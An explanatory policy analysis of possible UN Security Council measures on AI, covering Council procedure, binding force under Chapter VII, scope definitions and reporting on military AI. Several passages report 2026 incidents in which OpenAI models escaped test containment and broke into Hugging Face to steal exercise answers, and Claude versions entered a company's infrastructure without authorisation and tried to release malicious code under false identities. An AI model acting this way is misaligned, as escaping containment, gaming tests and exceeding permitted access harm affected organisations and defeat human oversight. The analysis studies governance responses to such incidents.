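# Measures a UN Security Council resolution on AI and international security could contain

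## The Security Council's powers and its record on AI

The UN Charter gives the United Nations Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind all 193 UN member states. Since July 2023 it has discussed artificial intelligence in at least five formal meetings, where scientists, company executives, ministers and the UN Secretary-General have proposed measures, a few of them quite specific. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a Council resolution devoted to AI.

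A resolution on AI would have existing language to build on. Council texts on terrorism, sanctions and peacekeeping already mention technology, and *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) collects the agreed wording in an annex. The study, by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council, attributes the shortage of formal texts on technology to divisions among states, especially the permanent members.

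### Who sits on the Council and how it decides

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave on 31 December, so five new delegations will join partway through negotiations on a text circulated this winter.

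A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text can instead abstain and let it pass with nine votes from other members. Since 2022, a standing rule has required the General Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, which makes a veto more awkward to cast but does not undo it.

The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. The presidency rotates monthly among the Council's members, and the president draws up the programme of work. Each of the five formal meetings on AI took place because that month's president wanted it. This explains much of the Council's record on AI, since a president can easily arrange a meeting but any permanent member can block a text.

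The Council can put its views in writing in several forms. Members vote on a resolution. It has a preamble, which gives reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which state what the Council decides, asks or recommends. A presidential statement is not voted on, but all fifteen members must agree to it. The president reads it out at a formal meeting on behalf of the Council, and it becomes an official document. A press statement also needs the agreement of all fifteen, but the president only gives it to the media, and it has the least weight.

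Press statements and presidential statements ask less of states than a resolution can, but they are not always easier to agree. Any one of the Council's fifteen members, including the elected ones, can block a presidential statement, whereas a resolution can pass despite several abstentions and even some votes against. For example, members prepared a statement on terrorism for the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News page for the anniversary, it was to be the Council's first on terrorism in five years and followed reportedly tense talks over which groups to name and over new language on technology.

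### What the General Assembly does instead

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote and none with a veto. Its resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations, but it can speak for the whole membership, which the Council mostly cannot, and it can pass a text over heavy opposition.

The first UN resolution on AI came from the General Assembly. *US spearheads first UN resolution on artificial intelligence* (Lederer, 2024) describes the American draft, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and equal access for developing countries. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. Consensus has since become harder to reach. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on access to AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with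 42 abstentions. The draft explicitly excludes military applications and was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

The Assembly has also created the UN's standing institutions on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a shared body of evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all of them discuss it. A Council resolution that set up a second panel or dialogue would duplicate these and annoy states not on the Council. The stronger case for going to the Council is that, unlike the Assembly, it can bind states and has a small membership that includes the two leading AI powers and can meet at short notice.

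### What makes a measure actionable

An actionable measure is a provision that names who must act, what they must do, by when or on what trigger, and how anyone can tell whether they did it. Two invented clauses show the difference. Here is a vague one:

> *Encourages* Member States to promote the safe, secure and responsible development and use of artificial intelligence.

Every government could vote for this, and no government could ever breach it. It falls on all states equally, "promote" could mean a speech or a statute, and there is no date and no evidence to look for. Compare:

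> *Requests* each Member State to notify the affected State and the Secretary-General in writing within 72 hours of learning that an AI model developed on its territory has gained unauthorised access to a computer system in another State, and *requests* the Secretary-General to send the Council every six months a list of the notifications received.

The state where the developer works must send a written notice to two recipients within 72 hours of learning of the intrusion. Outsiders can check this using the six-monthly list.

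A list of notices is an imperfect check because it cannot show incidents that a government kept to itself. A state with no entries may have had nothing to report or may have stayed quiet. The second recipient helps, since a state that discovers a break-in on its own systems can see that no notice came. A case like this could have arisen in 2026. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June. Australia's prime minister told the press about it on 23 September.

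A clause can be actionable without being binding. The second clause is only a request, so a state could lawfully ignore it, though everyone could see that it had. How much force a clause has depends on its verb and on whether the Council acts under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to compel states.

### Three subjects that a text on AI might address

"AI and international security" covers at least three problems, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another.

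Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any function, from logistics and intelligence to choosing targets. Governments themselves are the actors, and they hold the relevant information, much of it secret, so the Council would be asking states to restrain or disclose their own conduct. UN Secretary-General Guterres's December 2024 speech to the Council, *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, described recent conflicts as testing grounds for military AI and said that its integration with nuclear weapons, in particular, must be avoided at all costs.

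Misuse by non-state actors occurs when a person, company or armed group acting without a state's lawful authority uses AI to do deliberate harm. The usual concern is that AI could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. To prevent such misuse, a state has to control the conduct of others through criminal law, export rules or duties on AI companies. The Council has dealt with threats from non-state actors before, building its counter-terrorism system on resolution 1373 after the attacks of September 2001.

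The loss of human control over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the newest of these subjects for the Council. It can happen without anyone intending harm, including when a lawful company is testing its models. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models. Laws against terrorists do not address such cases. The useful measures concern how companies test and contain their models, and who is told when containment fails.

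These subjects overlap. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* asked whether algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war, which is both a military question and a loss-of-control question. The victim of an attack may also struggle to tell the cases apart. Security Council Report points out that tracing a cyber operation to a particular device may still not reveal who ordered it. If an escaped AI agent is responsible, there may be nobody who ordered it. A government under attack could mistake an accident in a company's laboratory for a hostile act by that company's home state. On my reading of the Charter, that risk is the plainest link between frontier models and the Council's ordinary business.

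### The Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Besides Guterres, the Council heard Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the official summary, the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Clark warned that a system that improves understanding of biology can also help build biological weapons, and urged governments to develop robust ways of evaluating AI systems so that they can hold companies to account. Many members wanted to keep human decision-making in autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Most of the speakers' requests were for a framework of some kind, with few details.

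The United States convened the next formal meeting, the Council's 9,821st, on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* records nineteen speeches in a little over two hours. Members had also begun to use Arria-formula meetings, which are informal, can be hosted by any member and produce no Council decision. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023, on hate speech and disinformation, and one by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea in April 2025, on trustworthy AI for peace and security.

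On 24 September 2025 the Republic of Korea held an open debate, a format in which states outside the Council may also speak. Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired it, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named Guterres and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi as the briefers. Two years after the first meeting, the Council's role was still in question: one aim stated in the United Nations notice of the debate was to "consider the potential role of the Security Council" in dealing with AI. Guterres renewed his call for a treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons operating without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

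On 31 December 2025, four Council members followed with a joint statement, which commits only the governments that signed it. An informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 was not a formal meeting either.

The Council's focus shifted after AI incidents in the summer of 2026. France, which held the presidency that September, called a ministerial meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" for the 23rd (UN press release SC/16462). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the reasons in an essay. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents it to French readers. He wrote that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July to steal the answers to the exercise they were meant to solve. Several versions of Anthropic's model Claude had also entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation and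 tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot added that it would be naive to suppose governments knew of every such incident.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls this the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France's legal argument for the meeting went beyond the incidents. It argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The briefers were Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of three AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face). The United States opposed any global regulator, while China favoured closer international cooperation.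 The meeting produced no written agreement, and Lautier remarked in *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse* that nobody had really expected one.

Latvia convened the most recent debate, on 24 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) gives the theme as "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change", so the debate covered drones and other technologies as well as AI. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met six days before the debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the UN News page for the debate.

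Guterres used the occasion for a long list of calls. In the account of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), they included:

- common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and safeguards to match;
- a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight";
- accountability for the companies that build the systems, on the model of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy;
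- human control over the use of force, with any decision to use nuclear weapons resting with human beings alone;
- urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

Guterres added that technology companies should recognise that they may bear legal responsibility when their products contribute to violations of international law, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. That same morning, Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported his separate appeal for states to create a global AI safety framework within a year.

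Other bodies could do most of the work on this list. Guterres wanted states to build cooperation through the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which both belong to the Assembly, and a weapons treaty needs negotiators from far more countries than the Council's fifteen. The week before, around 100 countries had tried and failed in Geneva to open such negotiations. Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over technology from destabilising international peace, but he did not say what that would mean in a resolution.

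There is no public sign of a draft Council resolution on AI, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Members negotiate in private, and a government can consult the permanent members for weeks before a text reaches the press. The Russian draft reported in November is for a General Assembly resolution.

### The measures on the table

Most of the concrete ideas date from 23 September 2026, and most came from the invited briefers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the executives asked for, and Bengio's text is public in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. All four briefers wanted some system for reporting AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. They agreed on this even though Bengio accused the companies of reckless risk-taking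 and two of the other briefers head those companies. Their agreement may partly reflect how little such a system would cost the companies compared with the licences and compulsory insurance that Bengio also proposed.

Governments were less specific. 尚 and 谭 (2026) summarise Barrot's request in the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* as common rules within the UN, stronger safeguards and oversight, and a global mechanism for governing AI. The minister had been more precise outside the Council in late August, when he asked for evaluation of models before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and an exchange of information between states after serious incidents, according to Boursorama's *IA*. Britain told the Council that it wanted rigorous testing and a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC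 on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

One prominent idea was raised at the General Assembly that week but never proposed to the Council. Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

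None of the proposals below is actionable yet. Delangue's comes closest because it specifies who would act (companies) and what they would do (hand over full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did). The right-hand column lists the main things a drafter would have to add.

| Measure | Who put it to the Council | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them | Bengio; Altman, Amodei and Delangue made similar requests (September 2026) | The definition, the recipient, a deadline |
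| Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats | Altman (September 2026) | Who runs them and who may join |
| Compulsory sharing of full agent traces | Delangue (September 2026) | The trigger, the recipient, protection for confidential data |
| Common standards for measuring capabilities and testing for risks | Altman, Amodei, United Kingdom (September 2026); Guterres (November 2026) | Who writes the standards and which models they cover |
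| Licences and liability insurance for frontier AI | Bengio (September 2026) | The licensing authority and the threshold |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei (September 2026) | A way to detect breaches |
| Systems that let states verify each other's commitments | Amodei (September 2026) | The commitments, and inspectors' access |
| A "speed limit" on models that improve themselves | Amodei (September 2026) | A unit of measurement |
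| A binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons | Guterres (September 2025, November 2026) | The forum, the scope, a new date |
| Human beings alone to decide on nuclear use | Guterres (November 2026) | A pledge by named states, and evidence that they keep it |
| UN rules and a global mechanism for governing AI | France (September 2026); Guterres asked for a framework with independent oversight (November 2026) | Nearly everything: members, powers, budget, date |
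| Sharing best practices to build national capacity | United States (September 2026) | Who shares what, and how often |

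## Deciding how binding each measure is and what it covers

Before working out the details of any of these measures, a drafter chooses how much legal force the paragraph should have and which AI systems or uses it should cover. A single resolution can order states to do one thing and only encourage another, and it can cover armed forces in one paragraph and company models in another.

### The Charter articles behind a binding text

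In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree "to accept and carry out" its decisions. Both articles are in Chapter V, which covers the Council's general powers. Governments have argued for decades about whether these articles are enough to bind states without Chapter VII.

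Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and can then recommend action or order it. Article 40 allows provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse without settling who is in the right. For instance, if an AI agent broke into another country's hospital systems, the Council could call on the developer's home state to have the model shut down while investigators worked out what happened. Article 41 allows sanctions and other measures short of force. Its list of examples is open-ended and includes interrupting "means of communication". Security Council Report says some lawyers read this as support for measures affecting digital networks.

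Chapter VII also helps answer a likely objection to AI measures, that they interfere in domestic affairs. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which seems to include how a country supervises its software companies. The article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, but governments could still dispute whether a general duty to regulate companies counts as enforcement.

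### The ladder of operative verbs

Each operative paragraph opens with a verb that signals its force. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

- "Encourages", "invites" and "urges" express a wish. A state that does nothing breaks no obligation. "Requests", when addressed to a state, belongs here too.
- "Calls upon" can be a strong recommendation or an order, depending on the rest of the text.
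- "Demands" and "requires" read as orders, though governments have disputed the first.
- "Decides that States shall" is the clearest way to impose a duty.

A weak verb such as "urges" creates no obligation, even in a resolution adopted under Chapter VII. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) gives the example of resolution 1782, which "urges" the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to work with the Council's sanctions experts. The same study found no presidential statement that members had clearly meant to be binding, so a drafter who wants an obligation needs a resolution.

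The paragraph should also address states. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council can directly bind a company or an armed group, but it can certainly bind the government of the country where a company operates.

### The Namibia test and the dispute over Chapter VII

The usual test for whether an unclear paragraph is binding comes from the International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). South Africa had refused to leave Namibia after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern the territory. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings inconsistent with that declaration. It then asked the Court what the legal consequences were for states.

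Some argued before the Court that the Council had only urged states to act. The Court replied that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to show its legal consequences. Applying this test, it held that paragraphs beginning "calls upon" were binding, and pointed to the preamble of an earlier resolution in the series, where the Council had recalled members' obligations under Article 25.

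The Court also found that Council decisions can bind states even when they are made outside Chapter VII. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without limiting them to enforcement. If it covered only enforcement decisions, it would be redundant, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those decisions binding.

France and the United Kingdom disagreed in later Council debates, maintaining that a decision binds states only after a finding under Article 39. Britain has been inconsistent. It had argued the opposite before the same Court in 1949, in a dispute with Albania. In 2006 it told North Korea to comply with its "obligations" under resolution 1695, a text on missiles that left out Chapter VII because China had strong reservations.

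The argument came back in March 2024, when the Council adopted resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan. The United States abstained and called the text non-binding. South Korea's representative questioned its force because it lacked the word "decides" and a reference to Chapter VII. Hannah Birkenkötter replied in Verfassungsblog's *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024) that the Council cannot bring about a ceasefire simply by deciding on one, so it has to demand it. She argued that if "calls upon" could bind states in the Namibia case, "demands" can too. An opinion piece in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also argued that the resolution was binding.

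The Court's reading fits the Charter better. Delegates at the San Francisco conference, which drew up the Charter, rejected a proposal to limit Article 25 to decisions made under the Council's specific powers. But advisory opinions do not bind governments, and only the Council can interpret its resolutions authoritatively. If a permanent member announces that a paragraph is not binding, the Court's 1971 opinion is unlikely to change its conduct.

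A drafter who wants to prevent this dispute should therefore include a finding under Article 39, the words "Acting under Chapter VII", and "decides" in each paragraph that imposes a duty. Security Council Report describes this combination as an attempted best practice. The format is also familiar. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013), 32 of the 53 resolutions adopted in 2012 referred to Chapter VII, compared with 10 of 37 adopted under it in 1990.

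Some governments dislike invoking Chapter VII because they associate it with military force. In sanctions resolutions on Iran and North Korea, the Council cited Article 41 of that chapter to make clear that it was not authorising force. A resolution on AI could do the same.

### One measure at four strengths

Take a modest measure, a national contact point for AI incidents. An invented paragraph might read:

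> *Encourages* Member States to designate a national contact point for AI incidents, reachable at any hour, and to send its details to the Secretary-General by 30 June 2027.

The task and the deadline can stay the same while the opening words change.

| Opening words | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|
| *Encourages* Member States to designate … | Consider the idea in good faith. It may then decline. |
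| *Calls upon* Member States to designate … | Probably the same, though a refusal would be more awkward. The paragraph could bind if the preamble recalled Article 25 and members described it as a duty in the debate. |
| *Decides* that Member States shall designate …, without Chapter VII | On the Court's view, name a contact point by the deadline. A government that holds the French and British view of 1971 could deny having any duty. |
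| *Determining* that [the named threat] constitutes a threat to international peace and security, *Acting under Chapter VII* of the Charter, *Decides* that Member States shall designate … | Name a contact point by the deadline, however it voted, and remove any obstacle in its own law. |

The good-faith duty in the first row comes from Judge Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Security Council Report quotes. He thought that even a recommendation from a UN body creates a rudimentary obligation to give it proper consideration. The duty in the last row would prevail over any conflicting treaty under Article 103 of the Charter. A state that missed the deadline would be in breach, but the Council would still have to agree on any response.

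Chapter VII looks excessive for this measure. States have already agreed to set up a voluntary UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents, and 121 had joined by January 2026, according to Security Council Report. Some of the other 72 UN members may lack the staff to answer calls at night, and a legal order would not change that. The wording "calls upon", with a deadline and a public list of which states have responded, would probably achieve most of what an order could. The case for compulsion is stronger where a government has a reason to keep quiet, as it might after an AI model from one of its own companies has broken into a foreign network.

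### What an Article 39 finding on AI would rest on

The drafter has to fill in the blank in the Chapter VII version by naming the threat. The Council has a lot of freedom in finding that a threat exists, since Security Council Report describes these findings as fundamentally political rather than strictly legal. The threat need not involve violence. In 2014 the Council found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it used a weaker phrase for COVID-19, which it called "likely to endanger" peace and security. That phrase comes from Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and using it does not allow the Council to impose sanctions.

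Drafters have little precedent to follow for AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the implications of AI for Article 39 findings as "underdeveloped". A drafter could base the finding on a named situation, a class of conduct or AI itself.

A finding about a situation might begin like this:

> *Determining* that the repeated intrusion of AI agents into government networks in [State] constitutes a threat to international peace and security,

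A finding about a specific incident is closest to the Council's ordinary work, because there is a place, a set of facts and a point at which the threat could end. The Ebola finding, for example, concerned one outbreak, not infectious disease in general. But somebody must first establish what happened. The NYU center argues that the Council's design assumes identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while AI can obscure both. The finding would also come after the harm, and might implicate a company based in a country with a veto. The incident may also be too minor. The July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a model stole test answers from a company, was alarming but is weak evidence of a threat to international peace.

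A finding about conduct could cover future cases:

> *Determining* that the use of AI by non-state actors to develop biological weapons constitutes a threat to international peace and security,

Resolutions 1373, on terrorism, and 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, offer a model for a general finding about the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Such a finding also has political appeal, since no government wants to defend the people it targets. In the November 2026 debate, India's ambassador called misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", ETV Bharat reported. But a general finding would expose the Council to the charge that it is legislating for the world. It also would not cover accidents, such as a model escaping during a test, because they involve no deliberate misuse. A drafter could instead name a failure, such as "operating frontier models without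 effective containment", but this would single out a handful of companies and their home governments, and would need an agreed standard for "effective".

The broadest option is to find that frontier AI itself is a threat. Bengio gave the Council the best reasons for doing so in September. He warned that AI beyond human control is a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), and said that the companies themselves admit catastrophic risks (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Timing strengthens the case, because a danger that becomes visible only once a system is in wide use may by then be hard to contain, so waiting for an incident could mean acting too late.

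The case against is stronger in a legal text, because the Charter's rules on peace and security depend on effects, whatever the means. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, made a similar argument in remarks carried by the Russian television channel 5-tv in *Нейросети могут убивать*. He said that new technologies do not cause conflicts by themselves and that everything depends on how people use them. Russia has its own reasons for keeping AI out of the Council, but the argument is sound for present uses. It is weaker for loss of control, where the worry is that a system acts in ways nobody chose.

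A finding on the technology would also put hospital software in the same category as weapons unless the drafter defined the technology narrowly. It could give the Council grounds for sanctions against any country that develops AI. The United States and China can both veto resolutions, so both would have to let such a finding pass.

The conduct-based finding is therefore the most usable one for deliberate misuse. For loss of control, a drafter could borrow the wording of the COVID-19 resolution, state that uncontained AI agents are "likely to endanger" peace and security, and then introduce the measures with "calls upon". This would leave their legal force uncertain, but the Council would not have to declare a whole technology a threat.

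### Defining what the text covers

The contact-point paragraph has another gap, since states have not agreed on what an AI incident is, or on what AI is. According to Security Council Report, the UN generally uses the term "AI" for systems "designed and trained" to do things that people think require human-like intelligence, such as learning, predicting and choosing between options.

A definition like this is convenient because it gives every paragraph the same subject, but it is broad enough to cover spam filters and translation tools along with frontier models. Yet it can miss dangerous systems. The word "trained" could exclude a program that picks targets by fixed rules, although the UN's trade and development body counts rule-based systems as the first wave of AI. People also change their minds about which tasks require intelligence once machines do them routinely.

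A list of functions is easier for a defence ministry to apply because officials can check which of their systems fall under it. The list might cover AI used for "target selection, intelligence analysis, nuclear command and control, and offensive cyber operations". But it would not cover functions it omits, and a government can relabel target selection as "decision support". This list would also have missed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because their assigned function was to solve an exercise, unless someone had classified their test as an offensive operation.

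Defining the subject by effect fits the Charter best, because the International Court of Justice has held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". An incident clause could cover "any event in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to an ICT system in another State". The UN Convention against Cybercrime already defines an information and communications technology (ICT) system, broadly, as a device or group of devices that automatically processes electronic data, so the drafter would have one fewer term to argue about. But because effects are known only afterwards, a government could use this wording to decide when to report a break-in, but not which models to test before release. Unless the clause covered attempts, it would also miss cases where the developer stopped an AI system from escaping.

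No single scope clause will suit a whole resolution. Incident reporting can be scoped by an AI system's effects and military commitments by its function, while duties to test models need a definition narrow enough to cover only frontier systems. Drafters can define the scope separately in each paragraph, but this makes the text longer and gives states more to negotiate.

### The line between military and civilian AI

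The General Assembly has mostly addressed civilian and military AI in separate texts. The American-drafted resolution of March 2024 applies to AI "in the non-military domain". In December 2024, according to the United Nations, Guterres told the Council about two Assembly resolutions on AI cooperation and capacity-building. A third, on the military domain, was still awaiting consideration, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December. The Russian draft approved in committee this November also leaves out military uses.

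Separate texts on military and civilian AI let states that disagree about weapons cooperate on development, and keep defence secrets out of discussions about schools and hospitals. The Council has less room to separate the two. At its first AI meeting, Guterres warned that "both military and non-military applications" of AI could have serious consequences for peace, according to The Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*. In November 2026 he told members that the blurring line between civilian and military technology raised questions about accountability, Xinhua reported.

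General-purpose models are the hardest to classify as military or civilian. A company might train a model for office work, sell it to a bank and license it to an army. Whether the model is military could depend on who built it, who is using it or what they are using it for. The Assembly's military resolutions add a complication because they treat international law as applying throughout the life cycle of military AI capabilities, which for a licensed model may have begun in a civilian laboratory years before the army used it.

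A drafter should therefore be careful with the phrase "in the non-military domain". In an incident-reporting paragraph it would create an easy way out: a government could withhold a report by stating that the escaped model was under test for its defence ministry. Dropping the phrase altogether would alarm the same ministry, which would not want to reveal how it uses AI. A narrower exemption could protect the secret without exempting the model:

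> *Affirms* that paragraph 4 applies to AI incidents regardless of whether the AI system has civilian or military users, and does not require any State to disclose information about military operations or capabilities.

A government could still overuse the exemption, but it would have to send a notice first, and the affected state would at least know that an AI system was involved.

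## Asking states to report on their military AI

A reporting clause asks governments to describe some part of their conduct at regular intervals, in a form that others can compare. For military AI, the obvious subject is a state's rules, since few governments would tell their rivals what their systems can do. These reports put on record what each government says its armed forces must do, so that other states can hold it to that later. Accidents need a separate clause on urgent notices, because periodic reports are too slow.

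The idea has some backing at the UN. In September 2025, Guterres asked the Council for more transparency and confidence-building on military AI (United Nations, transcript of *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). His disarmament advisers have made confidence-building and transparency, for weapons in general, the theme of their work for 2026 and 2027 (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026).

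### How a reporting clause works

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a useful model. The General Assembly set it up in 1991, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs it. Every year governments report their imports and exports of seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and missiles, along with small arms. Drafters of an equivalent for AI have to decide what states report, to whom, how often and in what format, whether the reports become public, and what happens when a state does not report.

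AI is harder to count than tanks because one model can run on thousands of devices and an update can change all of them overnight. In a clause on military AI, the Council should therefore ask states about documents and procedures, which a state either has or lacks.

The register's reports go to the Secretary-General through UNODA. In a note of 18 February, UNODA (2026) asked every UN mission to submit 2025 data by 31 May. The Council could instead create its own committee to receive reports, as it did under resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. Members would have to negotiate that committee's mandate as well as the form.

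Arms sales change from year to year, so annual reports make sense for the register. A policy on military AI may stay the same for longer, so a report every two years would probably be enough. Governments already report that often on the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms. According to UNODA, 100 countries did so in 2024.

Governments can fill in the register's form online, and their answers appear automatically in a public database. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, also submit annual declarations, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page makes a country's declaration public only if that country agrees.

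A state that ignores the register faces no penalty. UNODA asks any government with no imports or exports to file a "nil report", so that it can distinguish states that traded nothing from those that did not answer. A government that expects no trade can file a nil report that lasts three years.

An AI clause would need careful wording on nil reports, in which states declare that they have nothing to report. Military AI includes logistics software, and a defence ministry may not know whether a program it bought contains AI. An official can more safely report that the ministry has no written policy on military AI than that it has no military AI.

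### What a state can report without revealing its capabilities

At least five kinds of information would be useful to other governments and of little help to an enemy:

- **National policy.** A state can give the title and date of its policy on military AI and attach a copy. A growing number of states have adopted strategy documents of this kind, according to the Secretary-General's 2025 report on science and technology for the United Nations.
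- **Legal review.** This is a state's check that a new weapon or method of warfare is lawful before it is used. The report can name the office in charge and say whether it repeats the check after a software update, without identifying any weapon.
- **Human control.** A state can say which decisions a person must take and at what level of command. It should leave out how long that person has to decide, because an enemy could plan an attack around the delay.
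- **Testing and training.** The useful facts are whether a system must pass tests before use, and whether operators must train on it first. Test scores would expose weaknesses.
- **Responsible office.** Other governments need a name and a working telephone number.

A request in 2025 gives some idea of how governments might respond. In resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the subject, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. UNODA wrote to governments on 12 February 2025, and 31 member states had replied by the 11 April deadline. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) reprints their answers. UNODA's webpage *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* lists later replies, so 31 is not the final total.

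A similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024 drew submissions from 73 states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, suggest that more states responded because they have more developed positions on those weapons, or more capacity to address them. The 31 states that answered the military AI request by the deadline were also an uneven sample. They included China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States, and Egypt was the only African country among them.

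Some replies were quite specific. France named a system that sifts acoustic data for its operators and a translation tool that works without a network. It also said that a weapon must undergo legal review when new components may significantly change its effects. Germany wrote that its forces use AI to help detect crises early and that they follow NATO's six principles of responsible use. India described a framework it is developing to evaluate AI for defence. China endorsed human control over weapons and opposed the pursuit of absolute military superiority, but it named no system, office or review procedure of its own.

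This is not quite a fair test of a reporting clause, because governments could fully answer the resolution's question about "opportunities and challenges" without describing their own practice. Drafters who want information about legal reviews need to ask for it explicitly.

### How earlier reporting schemes performed

UNODA published the figures for the arms register and for the UN Report on Military Expenditures, in which states declare their defence spending. The figures for biological declarations come from *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of CBW Events' independent reports on Biological Weapons Convention meetings.

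| Scheme | States that could report | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of Conventional Arms | 193 | 74 | 65, later 71 | 75 |
| Report on Military Expenditures | 193 | 63 | 57 | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention declarations | 189 | 106 | 113 | 101 by mid-August |

UNODA gave two totals for the number of states that reported to the register in 2024, probably because some filed late. Even the higher total is well under half the UN's membership. Since 175 states have reported at least once, about 100 that had reported before did not do so in 2025, although some may have been relying on a nil report covering three years.

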